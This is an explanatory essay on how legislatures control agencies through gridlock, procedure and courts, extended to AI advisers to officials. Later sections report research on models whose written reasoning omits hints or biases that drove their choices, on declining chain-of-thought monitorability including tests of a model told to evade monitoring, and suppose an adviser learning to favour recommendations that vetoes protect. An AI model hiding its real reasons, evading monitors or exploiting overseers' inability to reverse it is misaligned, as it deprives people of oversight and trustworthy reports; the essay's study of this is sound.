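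This example, like McCubbins and colleagues' version, leaves out veto overrides. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override a veto, so an isolated President gives the agency less protection than in the example.

### How a majority comes apart

The argument also holds without vetoes. McCubbins and colleagues describe a single chamber whose three members decide by majority vote. Policy now has two dimensions: how strict the pollution rules are and how far they favour established factories over new ones. One member, the chair, controls which bills come to a vote. The other two, here called Ames and Boyd, can only vote for or against them.

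The chair needs one colleague's vote, so the chair proposes the bill closest to the chair's own ideal that Ames will support, and it passes. The agency then implements a different policy, which Ames prefers to the law. Ames will not vote to restore the original law, so the chair has to write a bill that Boyd will support. Boyd prefers the new law to the original, but the chair and Ames are both worse off under it.

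Nobody's preferences have changed, and everyone can see what the agency did. The chair and Ames would both gain if Ames could promise to vote for the original law, but once that bill reached the floor, Ames would prefer the agency's policy and vote no. If the members' positions were slightly different, any one or two of them could lose. Even a member who opposed the original law therefore has some reason to fear an unpredictable agency and to accept constraints on it in advance.

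### Clean air in the 1970s

McCubbins and colleagues illustrate the theory with the Clean Air Act. In 1970 Congress told the EPA to set uniform national limits on air pollution. The agency concluded that Congress had not meant to prevent air cleaner than the limits from getting somewhat dirtier. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the EPA to reject state plans that allowed significant deterioration in clean areas. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in force.

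The EPA complied in 1974 by issuing rules that put clean areas into three classes. In the strictest class, almost any change counted as significant, while in the loosest class, pollution could rise to the national limit. A company that built a plant in a clean region now had to meet requirements almost as demanding as those in a polluted one, so older factories in the Northeast and Midwest faced less of a threat from new competitors elsewhere.

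McCubbins and colleagues infer from the chambers' bills and the states their members represented that the House wanted the strictest rules and the most protection for established firms, the President wanted the least of both, and the Senate was in between. The ruling therefore moved policy towards what the House wanted, and the House had no reason to reverse it. The Nixon administration proposed abolishing the requirement, without success. A compromise between the two chambers failed at the end of the 1976 session, and the law Congress passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's 1974 rules. It mainly changed the procedures the EPA would have to follow in future.

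This reading depends on Congress not having wanted the protection in 1970. The best evidence for that is that the two chambers spent years arguing over a requirement that, according to the court, they had already enacted. But a policy can also survive because most legislators have come to like it. In 1976 Senator William Scott proposed barring federal standards stricter than the national limits until a commission had studied the question, which would have temporarily restored something close to the 1970 policy. The Senate rejected the proposal by 74 votes to 17. Some senators may have voted against it because they thought the House would never agree, but the margin suggests that most did not want the old policy back. The theory also assumes one President with fixed preferences, but the presidency changed hands twice between the ruling and the 1977 law.

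The case is also an indirect test of a theory about agencies, because a court changed the policy over the EPA's objections. But it shows that an outside decision, whoever makes it, can become the starting point for all later bargaining.

### Repeated dealings and united governments

McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on a single round of play, and they assume that all the players know each other's preferences. If the agency is unsure what the President wants, going to the edge of the gridlock interval is risky. If it implements 9 and the President turns out to want 7, the President will accept anything down to 5, which is just far enough to restore the original bargain.

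Politicians who expect to meet again can also agree to protect one another. Suppose a new rule like this one comes up every year, the agency is equally likely to move it from 5 to 8 or from 5 to 2, and losses grow with the square of the distance. If the changes stand, the President loses 1 when the rule moves to 8 and 49 when it moves to 2, an average of 25. If all three always restore 5, the President loses 16 every year. Keeping the pact when the agency has chosen 8 adds 15 to the President's loss that year but reduces the loss in each later year by an average of 9. The pact is worth keeping if the President gives each year at least 62.5% of the weight of the year before. A President about to leave office therefore has little reason to keep it.

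Duggan, Kalandrakis and Manjunath (2008) analysed a repeated game between a president and a legislature in which each period's policy becomes the next period's status quo and party control changes at random. They found that the players compromise on their ideal policies for strategic reasons, which fits the idea that politicians who will meet again do not take everything they can get.

The result changes more when the principal is united. If the House, Senate and President wanted 4, 5 and 6, the agency could move policy by only 1 in either direction before they could agree to correct it. If all three wanted 5, they could reverse any departure completely. A parliamentary government with a secure single-party majority is close to this, but a coalition government may not be if each partner can block a bill.

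The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* describes the legislative veto, a clause that let Congress, or sometimes a single committee, stop an executive action by its own vote, without the President's approval. If the agency had set the limit at 5 and later tried to raise it to 8, such a clause could have let the House alone keep it at 5. The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983. Congress passed the Congressional Review Act in 1996 to review agency rules, but as Herz explains in *The Legislative Veto in Times of Political Reversal*, a resolution overturning a rule under the Act must pass both chambers and then go to the President. The Act does make reversal easier in other ways. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that it provides a fast track through the Senate and bars an agency from reissuing an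 overturned rule in substantially similar form.

Ballotpedia (2025) counts 42 resolutions that have overturned rules under the Congressional Review Act, 22 of them in 2025. Donald Trump signed 38 of the 42, all in years when Republicans also controlled both chambers. The timing reflects a provision that lets a new Congress strike down rules from the last months of the previous administration, as The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* describes. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, but the small share overturned is weak evidence because most rules are routine and nobody wants to reverse them. Better evidence comes from the 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed, 11 of them by Joe Biden in 2023 and 2024, which are listed in Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed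 under the Congressional Review Act*. In each case, majorities in both chambers voted to overturn a rule and the President's veto kept it in place.

An agency's freedom to act inside the gridlock interval can be useful. The deadlock that prevents Congress from reversing an agency also prevents it from updating a law when circumstances change. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) argue that an autonomous agency can make up for this by adjusting policy itself.

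### When the agent can only advise

If an AI adviser recommends that Congress raise the limit from 5 to 8, the limit stays at 5 unless Congress changes it, and the House can refuse to do so.

The House loses that option when the adviser serves someone who can act alone, such as an agency head or a minister. If the EPA adopts 8 because an AI adviser recommended it, the President will veto a return to 5 just as before, because the veto does not depend on who proposed the number. Congress may be able to stop the agency from using the adviser, but neither that nor full records of how the system reached its answer would restore the old limit. An adviser to an official who can act alone can therefore have a more lasting effect than an adviser to the whole legislature.

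The Trump administration acted on an AI system's output in this way in April 2025, when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded with money from Congress. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Miami Herald reports that a former DOGE employee testified to never having defined "DEI" in the prompts or known how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT flagged a museum's grant to replace its heating and air-conditioning equipment, and officials cancelled it (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*).

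The endowment's chairperson, not ChatGPT, cancelled the grants by signing the notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. But the notices changed the status quo for every recipient at once. In July 2025 a federal judge suspended the cancellations and barred the agency from giving the money to others, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that she did not order it to pay. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, told its members that the agency would release no more funds during the lawsuit.

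The judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026, 13 months after the letters went out. In *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, Collins (2026) reports that the judge rejected the government's argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The officials had wanted to cut such grants before they consulted the system, so this is not a case of an adviser misleading its user. It does show that officials can quickly act on a list of suggestions in ways that are slow to undo. The recipients also had a remedy that many victims of bad advice would lack, because the cancellations were illegal. If the cancellations had been lawful but mistaken, Congress would probably have needed a new law to reverse them, and the President whose administration made the cuts could have vetoed it.

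Advice can also become hard to reverse before any official acts on it. If power companies expect a limit of 8 because a respected AI adviser has recommended it, they may build plants to that standard, and the plants' owners and workers will then oppose a limit of 5. McCubbins and colleagues make a similar point about agencies, whose decisions gain new supporters before Congress can respond. A leaked warning that a bank is insolvent could start a run the same afternoon. If an adviser announces that the country can afford higher pensions, voters may react, and some legislators who opposed the increase may decide they can no longer vote against it. The advice has then changed what the principal wants, which the theory treats as fixed.

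An agent has to know where the gridlock interval ends to exploit it deliberately. Officials judge this from experience, while an AI adviser could estimate it from voting records and speeches, perhaps more accurately. The adviser could exploit the interval without having a political agenda. If a developer trained it to make recommendations that officials adopt and later governments leave alone, it might learn to favour policies that somebody with a veto will protect. A committee can refuse such a recommendation only if it examines it before an official acts on it and, if markets or voters are likely to react, before anyone publishes it.

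## Procedures that constrain an agency before it decides

A legislature often cannot repair an agency's decision afterwards, so it has to influence the decision beforehand. The most direct way is to write the answer into the law, which McCubbins and colleagues recommend whenever legislators can say what outcome they want. Legislators can't do that for fine particles, because the evidence is technical and keeps changing. In articles from 1987 and 1989, McCubbins and colleagues argued that in such cases a legislature can control how the agency decides and who takes part. Its members need to know whose interests should count, which politicians usually do, but not whether the limit should be 8 or 9. The same approach might suit a committee that cannot check an AI adviser's answers.

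### What each procedure makes an agency do

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Asimow (1994) sets out its basic steps in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* ("McNollgast" is the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast). The agency publishes a notice of its proposal, and anyone may comment in writing. With the final rule it issues a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Courts also require the agency to release critical test results and other technical data early enough for people to criticise them, and to answer comments that raise a material point. If the final rule is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, the agency must propose it again.

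Notice and comment prevents an agency from surprising politicians with a finished decision that already has supporters. The comments also show which groups a rule would hurt and how strongly they object. In practice, the process helps groups that follow official announcements and have the resources to write a good comment.

Advance warning may not stop an agency, though. In the earlier example, the House, the Senate and the President agreed on a limit of 5, and the agency wanted 8. If the agency has to announce its plan before acting, the President learns that he could gain from the change and may refuse to help block it. McCubbins and colleagues reply that politicians can agree to block changes in general before they know which of them a particular change would favour. For example, they can freeze many agencies' pending actions in a single spending bill.

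The duty to keep a written record and give reasons makes the agency depend on whoever has the evidence. Some laws also require a trial-like hearing where opponents can cross-examine witnesses. The agency must then support its finding with substantial evidence and explain why it rejected the alternatives. Regulated firms often hold most of the relevant data, so a demanding standard of evidence usually strengthens their position. The legislature can offset this by giving the agency money for its own research, or by paying for the participation of groups that are too poorly organised to appear otherwise. McCubbins and colleagues therefore count an agency's resources, as well as its formal procedures, among the tools of control.

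The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. American law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to show that a chemical was dangerous, so a chemical with equally weak evidence stayed on sale. (Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding about each new chemical before companies can manufacture it.) By assigning the burden, Congress decided in advance how uncertain cases would turn out, without having to know anything about a particular compound. It did the same for airlines. Before 1978 an airline had to prove that the public needed a new route before flying it. The Airline Deregulation Act instead made objectors prove that the service would do harm, and entry became much easier.

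Standing is the right to bring a case to court. An agency has more reason to answer a comment carefully if the group that sent it can sue. When a legislature widens or narrows standing, it therefore changes whose objections are risky to ignore.

All these steps take time. A Senate committee polled about a thousand lawyers who practised before eight major commissions, and the problem they mentioned most often was undue delay. McCubbins and colleagues noticed that reports kept recommending faster procedures and that Congress and presidents kept ignoring them. They concluded that politicians want some delay because it gives them and their supporters time to act while the old policy is still in force. Delay also helps anyone who likes the existing rule. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) added that groups that fail to stop a change within the agency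 get a second chance in court.

### Stacked decks and autopilot

A legislature can combine these tools so that the agency faces the same pressures that produced the law. If farmers and environmental groups won the fight over a bill, the bill can give both a strong position in the agency's proceedings. McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck. It makes decisions that favour those groups more likely, even on questions nobody had thought of when the law passed, though it does not determine any particular decision.

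McCubbins and colleagues also claim that such an agency runs on "autopilot". Suppose a clean air law gives factory owners a strong say, and ten years later a new filter makes pollution cheap to prevent. The owners stop objecting to strict limits in their comments, and the agency tightens its rules without a vote in Congress. If a favoured group loses interest or disappears, it also loses its influence over the agency. In the view of McCubbins and colleagues, legislators will not mind either change, because they wanted to satisfy their supporters rather than preserve a particular limit. The agency does not adjust in this way when the wishes of people left out of the procedure change.

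Their evidence comes from the procedural changes that Congress debated for the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The House wanted the EPA to meet a stricter standard of evidence, keep fuller records and let opponents cross-examine witnesses. Established industries strongly supported most of these changes. They had the data and the lawyers, while future plant owners were unlikely to attend a hearing. The Senate had proposed nothing similar. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the stricter standard and replaced cross-examination with written rebuttals.

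Congress also used outside studies to constrain the EPA. Under the 1977 law, the agency has to explain any important difference between a proposed rule and the recommendations of a scientific review committee or the National Academy of Sciences. Opponents can then use those recommendations against the agency in court. The law also created a National Commission on Air Quality, and legislators argued over who would sit on it and when it would report. Senator Frank Moss of Utah, a state with many national parks, proposed that Congress pass no new restrictions on clean areas until the commission had finished its study of them. The Senate rejected his proposal 63 to 31.

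A dispute about car repairs shows most clearly how a legislator can use procedure without technical knowledge. The 1970 law made carmakers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles. Independent mechanics feared that carmakers would honour the guarantee only if authorised dealers did the repairs. The House proposed cutting the guarantee to 18 months or 18,000 miles and letting the EPA restore the longer period only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) agreed. The FTC had already warned that the guarantee could harm competition, so members could predict its answer and vote for the proposal without an opinion on how long a catalytic converter should last. The Senate refused to give the FTC a veto, and the chambers settled on two years or 24,000 miles.

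These episodes are good evidence that legislators believe procedures affect policy, but weaker evidence that stacking the deck works. Most of the attempts failed, as McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge. Other legislators saw whom each proposal would help and voted it down.

### A car safety rule goes to court

A dispute over airbags shows how these steps work together. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, beginning with some 1982 models. Its safety agency had estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The department reopened the question within weeks of Ronald Reagan becoming president in January 1981. In April it postponed the rule by a year and proposed to abolish it. After taking written comments and holding public hearings, the agency abolished the rule in October. It explained that carmakers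 planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars and that owners could easily detach most of these belts. It therefore no longer trusted its earlier estimate of deaths prevented.

State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring airbags alone, because the agency's objections concerned only automatic belts. Five of them also thought it had dismissed the benefits of those belts too quickly. The Court sent the matter back without deciding whether airbags were worth their cost. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection from the 1987 models unless enough states required people to wear seat belts.

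Bremer writes in *Power Corrupts* that judicial review is meant to ensure that an agency's action is authorised by statute, nonarbitrary and procedurally proper. A judge can check this without knowing the right policy. The judge asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and gave reasons that connect the evidence to the decision. Judges also consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. A court can therefore uphold a mistaken rule or strike down a sensible one, depending on how well the agency explained it.

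Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law by the agency that administered it. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They may give weight to the agency's opinion, and they must respect a law that leaves a choice to the agency, but ambiguity alone no longer entitles the agency to choose.

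The ruling did not change how courts review an agency's judgements about facts and policy. Judges decide whether the Clean Air Act lets the EPA consider costs when it sets a particle limit, because that is a legal question. But the choice between a limit of 8 and 9 is mostly a question of evidence and policy, so courts still ask only whether the EPA's reasoning holds up.

*Loper Bright* makes it harder for an agency to reinterpret an old law each time a new president takes office. But it also increases the risk that courts will read a vague law in a way that departs from the legislature's original bargain, as one arguably did in the clean air ruling of 1972. McCubbins and colleagues thought procedures would restrain the Supreme Court even less than they restrain agencies, because only new legislation can correct the Court.

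### Does procedure favour the intended groups?

Asimow accepts that Congress sometimes writes special procedures to favour particular groups, but doubts that the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure does this. That procedure gives a law's opponents and supporters the same right to comment. It benefits whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes a rule, and those groups may have lost in Congress. Even some of the special procedures seem to be concessions to the losing side, which hopes the extra work will stop the agency from doing very much. Asimow also knew of no sign in the 1946 Act's legislative history that Congress meant it as a tool of political control.

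McNollgast later responded to arguments of this kind with a history of the Act. They pointed to a Senate committee report that listed "the effectuation of the declared policy of Congress" among the Act's aims. Their main argument concerned timing. In 1940 Congress passed the Walter–Logan bill, which would have imposed strict procedures on the agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal had created. New Deal Democrats opposed the bill, and Roosevelt vetoed it. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and the Democrats expected to lose the presidency. Thirteen years of Democratic presidents had also changed the courts, so New Dealers no longer feared hostile judges. They now supported procedural limits because these would make it harder for a Republican president to undo their policies.

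This is a good answer to the point about equal access, because procedures that slow every change help whoever already has the rules they want, even if both sides have the same right to comment. The statistical evidence is less direct. McNollgast found that legislators' support for New Deal regulation was the main explanation for how they voted on procedural reform, but the votes in the analysis were on the Walter–Logan bill, not the 1946 Act, which passed without a recorded vote.

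Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested whether an agency favours the groups that a law was meant to help, using a reform of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A 1989 law replaced Medicare's old system for paying physicians with a fee schedule that took effect on January 1, 1992. According to O'Sullivan (1998), in *Medicare*, the schedule was meant to relate the payment for each service to the resources used to provide it, including the physician's time, skill and effort. General practitioners could broadly expect to gain, while surgeons and some other specialists could expect cuts.

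The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, published a draft of the schedule in July 1991 and the final version in November. Balla found that the agency was more responsive to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to those whose fees the law was meant to raise. We would expect the opposite if the comment process stacked the deck in favor of the second group.

This is a serious problem for the claim that notice and comment favours a law's intended beneficiaries, though the evidence comes from one rule at one agency. People who face a loss often have more reason to complain than people who expect a gain, and an open comment process lets them do so. The law also barred courts from reviewing the main components of the schedule, so the agency had less reason than usual to fear a lawsuit from either side. Balla cautioned that Congress may still have had considerable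 influence by other means. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the draft two weeks after it appeared, so the early warning that McCubbins and colleagues describe seems to have worked even though the comments did not help the intended beneficiaries.

Woods used a survey of administrators in American state governments to study a different set of procedures. Many states make agencies assess a rule's costs and benefits, its risks or its economic impact before they adopt it. Administrators who worked under these requirements reported that elected officials had less influence over the content of rules than other administrators did, the opposite of what we would expect if the requirements were instruments of political control. The association was clearest for rules that had to pass a cost-benefit test.

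This may be because officials can resist a governor's demands more easily when they can point to a long technical analysis. But the survey measured administrators' perceptions, which are hard to interpret in light of the autopilot claim. If procedures already pushed agencies towards what politicians wanted, politicians would seldom need to intervene, so administrators might report little influence. States may also have adopted analysis requirements because their politicians already had trouble controlling agencies. The finding is clearer evidence against the idea that adding any procedure strengthens politicians than against the narrower claim that well-chosen procedures can do so.

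### Control, expertise and information

Even when a procedure makes an agency more obedient, the legislature may lose some of the agency's expertise. Kathleen Bawn analysed this trade-off in *Political Control versus Expertise* (1995). Legislators are unsure what the agency will do and which policy is best, and student notes archived on Wikisum summarise the result as a choice about which uncertainty to reduce. An independent agency can use its knowledge freely, but legislators cannot be sure how it will act. Tight procedures make its behaviour more predictable but limit how much it can use its knowledge.

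A calculation simpler than Bawn's model shows when control helps. Suppose the committee's best guess about the particle limit is typically wrong by 3 micrograms. The agency would find the right limit but then depart from it by 1 microgram, in a direction that nobody can predict and unrelated to the committee's error. If the loss is the square of the error, following the committee's guess gives a loss of 9 and leaving the agency alone gives a loss of 1. A procedure that pulls the agency's decision a tenth of the way towards the committee's guess reduces the loss only to 0.9, and pulling it a fifth of the way brings the loss back to 1. If the agency instead typically departs from the right limit by 3 micrograms, pulling its decision halfway cuts the loss from 9 to 4.5. Strong procedures are therefore most useful when the agency is unpredictable and the legislature's judgement is not much worse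 than the agency's.

Procedures can also bring in knowledge from outside the agency. In *An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (1999), Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo model interest groups as informants that know things about a policy that legislators do not. The cost of taking part helps make their information credible. Suppose that a lawsuit costs a trade association $2 million and has an even chance of overturning a rule. The association gains from suing only if the rule would cost its members more than $4 million, so legislators learn something about the size of the harm from whether it sues. They learn much less from a free comment, because a group can complain loudly about a trivial loss. Lowering the cost of a challenge brings in more groups but makes each challenge less informative.

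This reasoning also suggests why a legislature might want its opponents to take part. Legislators learn little when a group that always praises the agency's rules praises another one, but the group's rivals have reason to report the problems it leaves out. The equal access that Asimow cites as evidence against deck-stacking could make legislators better informed, even though it gives their supporters no advantage.

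The thesis also depends on courts to enforce the procedures, but *Administrative Law Agonistes* (McNollgast and Rodriguez 2008) describes courts and legislatures as partners whose interests only partly overlap. Judges tend to care most about individual rights and fair treatment, and they have reason to leave much of social and economic policy to politicians. Like agencies, they can also protect their decisions by choosing outcomes that split the coalition that passed the law.

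McNollgast and Rodriguez conceded that the earlier models had assumed courts would enforce the enacting legislature's bargain, and that there is a serious dispute about whether they should. That Congress tries to stack the deck, they wrote, does not mean that "we ought to let Congress get away with it". Justice William Rehnquist had raised a similar issue in his partial dissent in the airbag case, arguing that a change of government through an election was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. Procedures that keep an agency loyal to the Congress that enacted them also make it slower to respond to later voters.

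## Procedural duties for an AI adviser

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law to propose rules for AI systems that help govern AI, for example by working out which systems need safety testing. A committee taking advice from an AI on air pollution could adopt similar rules.

Under these rules, people would delegate to an AI system only for specific, limited purposes and give it a clear principle to follow, as Congress must do when it gives power to an agency. They would keep some matters for themselves or let AI systems work on them only under close instruction. Caputo suggests critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI as examples. The system would have to state its true reasons, not a plausible justification made up afterwards, and it would have to take and answer public comments. An accountable person would sign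 off on the most important decisions.

Caputo gives the example of setting the threshold at which an AI company must run a comprehensive evaluation of a system's dangers. Whoever sets the threshold has to understand what the system can do, what risks exist outside the company, and how harm could arise in fields from biology to cybersecurity. Caputo thinks the company could reasonably leave much of this work to an AI adviser, provided it gives the adviser clear guidance and a process to follow. The adviser would propose a threshold, and a person would accept or reject it.

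But a critical threshold is also one of the matters Caputo would reserve for humans. The two positions are compatible only if the person who signs off can tell a good threshold from a bad one. Otherwise the system has most of the real authority, and the person's approval is largely a formality.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and admits that administrative law does not fit many problems of governing AI. Both fields are changing quickly, and someone would still have to turn these lessons into precise rules for when to delegate.

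### A dossier, a trigger and an audit

Caputo's 2026 article sets out three specific devices for agencies that use AI. One is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to the record of its decisions when it adopted an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would describe what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs on different kinds of cases, and what happened when testers tried to make it fail. It would list the explanations the system can produce and their known weaknesses. It would log each change to the system, name the officials responsible for it, and explain what the vendor refuses to disclose. A system that sorts mail would need far less documentation than one that recommends denying disability benefits.

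A committee considering the particle limit would also need entries showing which of the 700,000 comments the system had read in full, who had given it instructions, and how well it had done on older pollution questions whose answers are now clearer. Caputo also proposes that agencies record whether human reviewers ever depart from the system's output. If a committee had accepted 200 out of 200 recommendations, its members should question whether they were really reviewing them.

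Developers keep retraining and replacing AI systems, so a dossier can soon be out of date. Caputo therefore proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change significantly altered the outcomes, the factors behind them or the treatment of particular groups. A new underlying architecture could also trigger these duties. The reasoning resembles the "logical outgrowth" test for final rules. If an update changes the standard that the agency applies in practice, the agency has in effect amended its rule, even if the rule's text is the same.

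A vendor's update could change the limit an AI adviser recommends to a committee from 9 in March to 8 in June, with no new study in between. The committee's staff could detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of past questions and rerunning them after every update. Their contract would need to require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available for comparison.

Under the third device, "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would fail.

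Congress has no direct equivalent of these duties, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to it and courts do not review its reasoning as they review an agency's. A chamber would have to write the duties into its own rules, which a later majority could waive. The chamber might let members rely on an audited adviser's technical findings unless someone pointed to a specific error. Minority members and outside groups would then need to see the dossier and get answers to their objections before the vote.

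Caputo says the proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the systems' complexity, in which case the dossier would only add paperwork.

### Do written reasons match what produced the answer?

Caputo's 2025 paper calls for AI systems to give reasons and suggests that reading a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer) might offer a better guarantee than human agencies can. But the 2026 article warns that demanding explanations invites rationalisation after the fact, and that courts would learn only that the agency can give a plausible account of the output.

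Officials rationalise too, and Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often cannot report what influenced their judgements. But a committee can question an official under oath, question colleagues separately, and compare their testimony with emails from the time. An AI adviser can also answer follow-up questions, but the answers come from the same system that gave the advice. Jones and Ünel's *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* notes that an official who asks a system to justify a safety standard may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how the system chose the standard.

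Researchers can test this by introducing something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that an authority favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

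*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The worst model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, and found that in 11.8% neither the working text nor the final answer acknowledged it. The exact rates depend on how researchers classify the text, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even so, a committee that receives only the final recommendation is likely to miss much that the working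 text would show.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are closer to public administration than exam questions with planted hints. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, then looked for differences that changed the decision without appearing among the model's reasons. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither decision would have seemed wrong on its own. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

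Overseers can do something like cross-examine an AI adviser by testing whether its stated reasons affect its choices. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among short profiles and say what a rejected profile lacked, then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. If the stated reason mattered, the model should now be more likely to choose that profile. For three models choosing among four options, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length, with an odds ratio of about 3.6. The effect did not reach significance with three other models, or when the first three had six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model said it lacked.

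A duty to give reasons can also change the advice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on affordable housing in which asking three models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied. A committee that introduced such a duty might therefore get different recommendations, but not necessarily better ones.

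Some researchers think the hint experiments overstate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an omission may only mean that the account is incomplete. An omission does not always make an explanation false, but an incomplete account is still a problem for a committee if it leaves out the factor that decided the matter. According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written steps tend to be faithful on hard problems, where a model needs them to reach the answer. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing long afterwards.

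Written reasoning is also useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. But this advantage may be shrinking. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the company's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Astra uses a "looped" architecture, and according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), experts fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people cannot read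 a model's reasoning at all. A legislature that made written reasoning its main safeguard would be relying on a feature that developers may not preserve.

### When the adviser can argue for anything

Suppose a committee expects half of its adviser's recommendations to be sound. If human officials can make a convincing case for 90% of sound recommendations but only 30% of unsound ones, a convincing case raises the probability that a recommendation is sound from 50% to 75%. If an AI adviser can make a convincing case for 99% of both, the probability stays at 50%. The AI adviser's memo may be better written than the official's, but it doesn't help the committee judge whether the advice is right.

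Current AI systems can argue both sides of a question. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that GPT-4o's arguments for and against the same answers to everyday questions swayed people's ratings of how plausible those answers were. A committee whose members find a memo persuasive should therefore ask for an equally strong memo defending a different limit. If both memos persuade them, they should not rely on persuasiveness to choose between the limits.

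Reasons still help when they contain claims that someone else can check. If the adviser cites a study to support its estimate of how many deaths a limit of 9 would prevent, staff can read the study and redo the calculation. Caputo recommends checking every citation against the record and testing claims about what drove a decision by comparing them with the system's behaviour in similar cases. The committee could also ask which assumption would have to change for the answer to become 8. Members may be able to judge that assumption, particularly if it is partly a question of values, such as how much weight to give future illness.

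Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency is on firmer legal ground if its officials choose among three standards proposed by an AI system, each presented with its advantages and disadvantages, than if they adopt the system's single proposal without further explanation. Three options also make it easier for a committee to see the trade-offs. However, an adviser that writes all three can make its favourite look like the sensible compromise by choosing two unattractive alternatives, so at least one option should come from somebody else.

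Jones and Ünel expect courts to uphold a rule that is well supported and coherent on its face, usually without examining how the agency used AI. This standard is demanding when officials write the rules themselves, because a weak case is hard to disguise. It becomes less demanding as coherent defences become easier to write.

### Waiting periods and unread analysis

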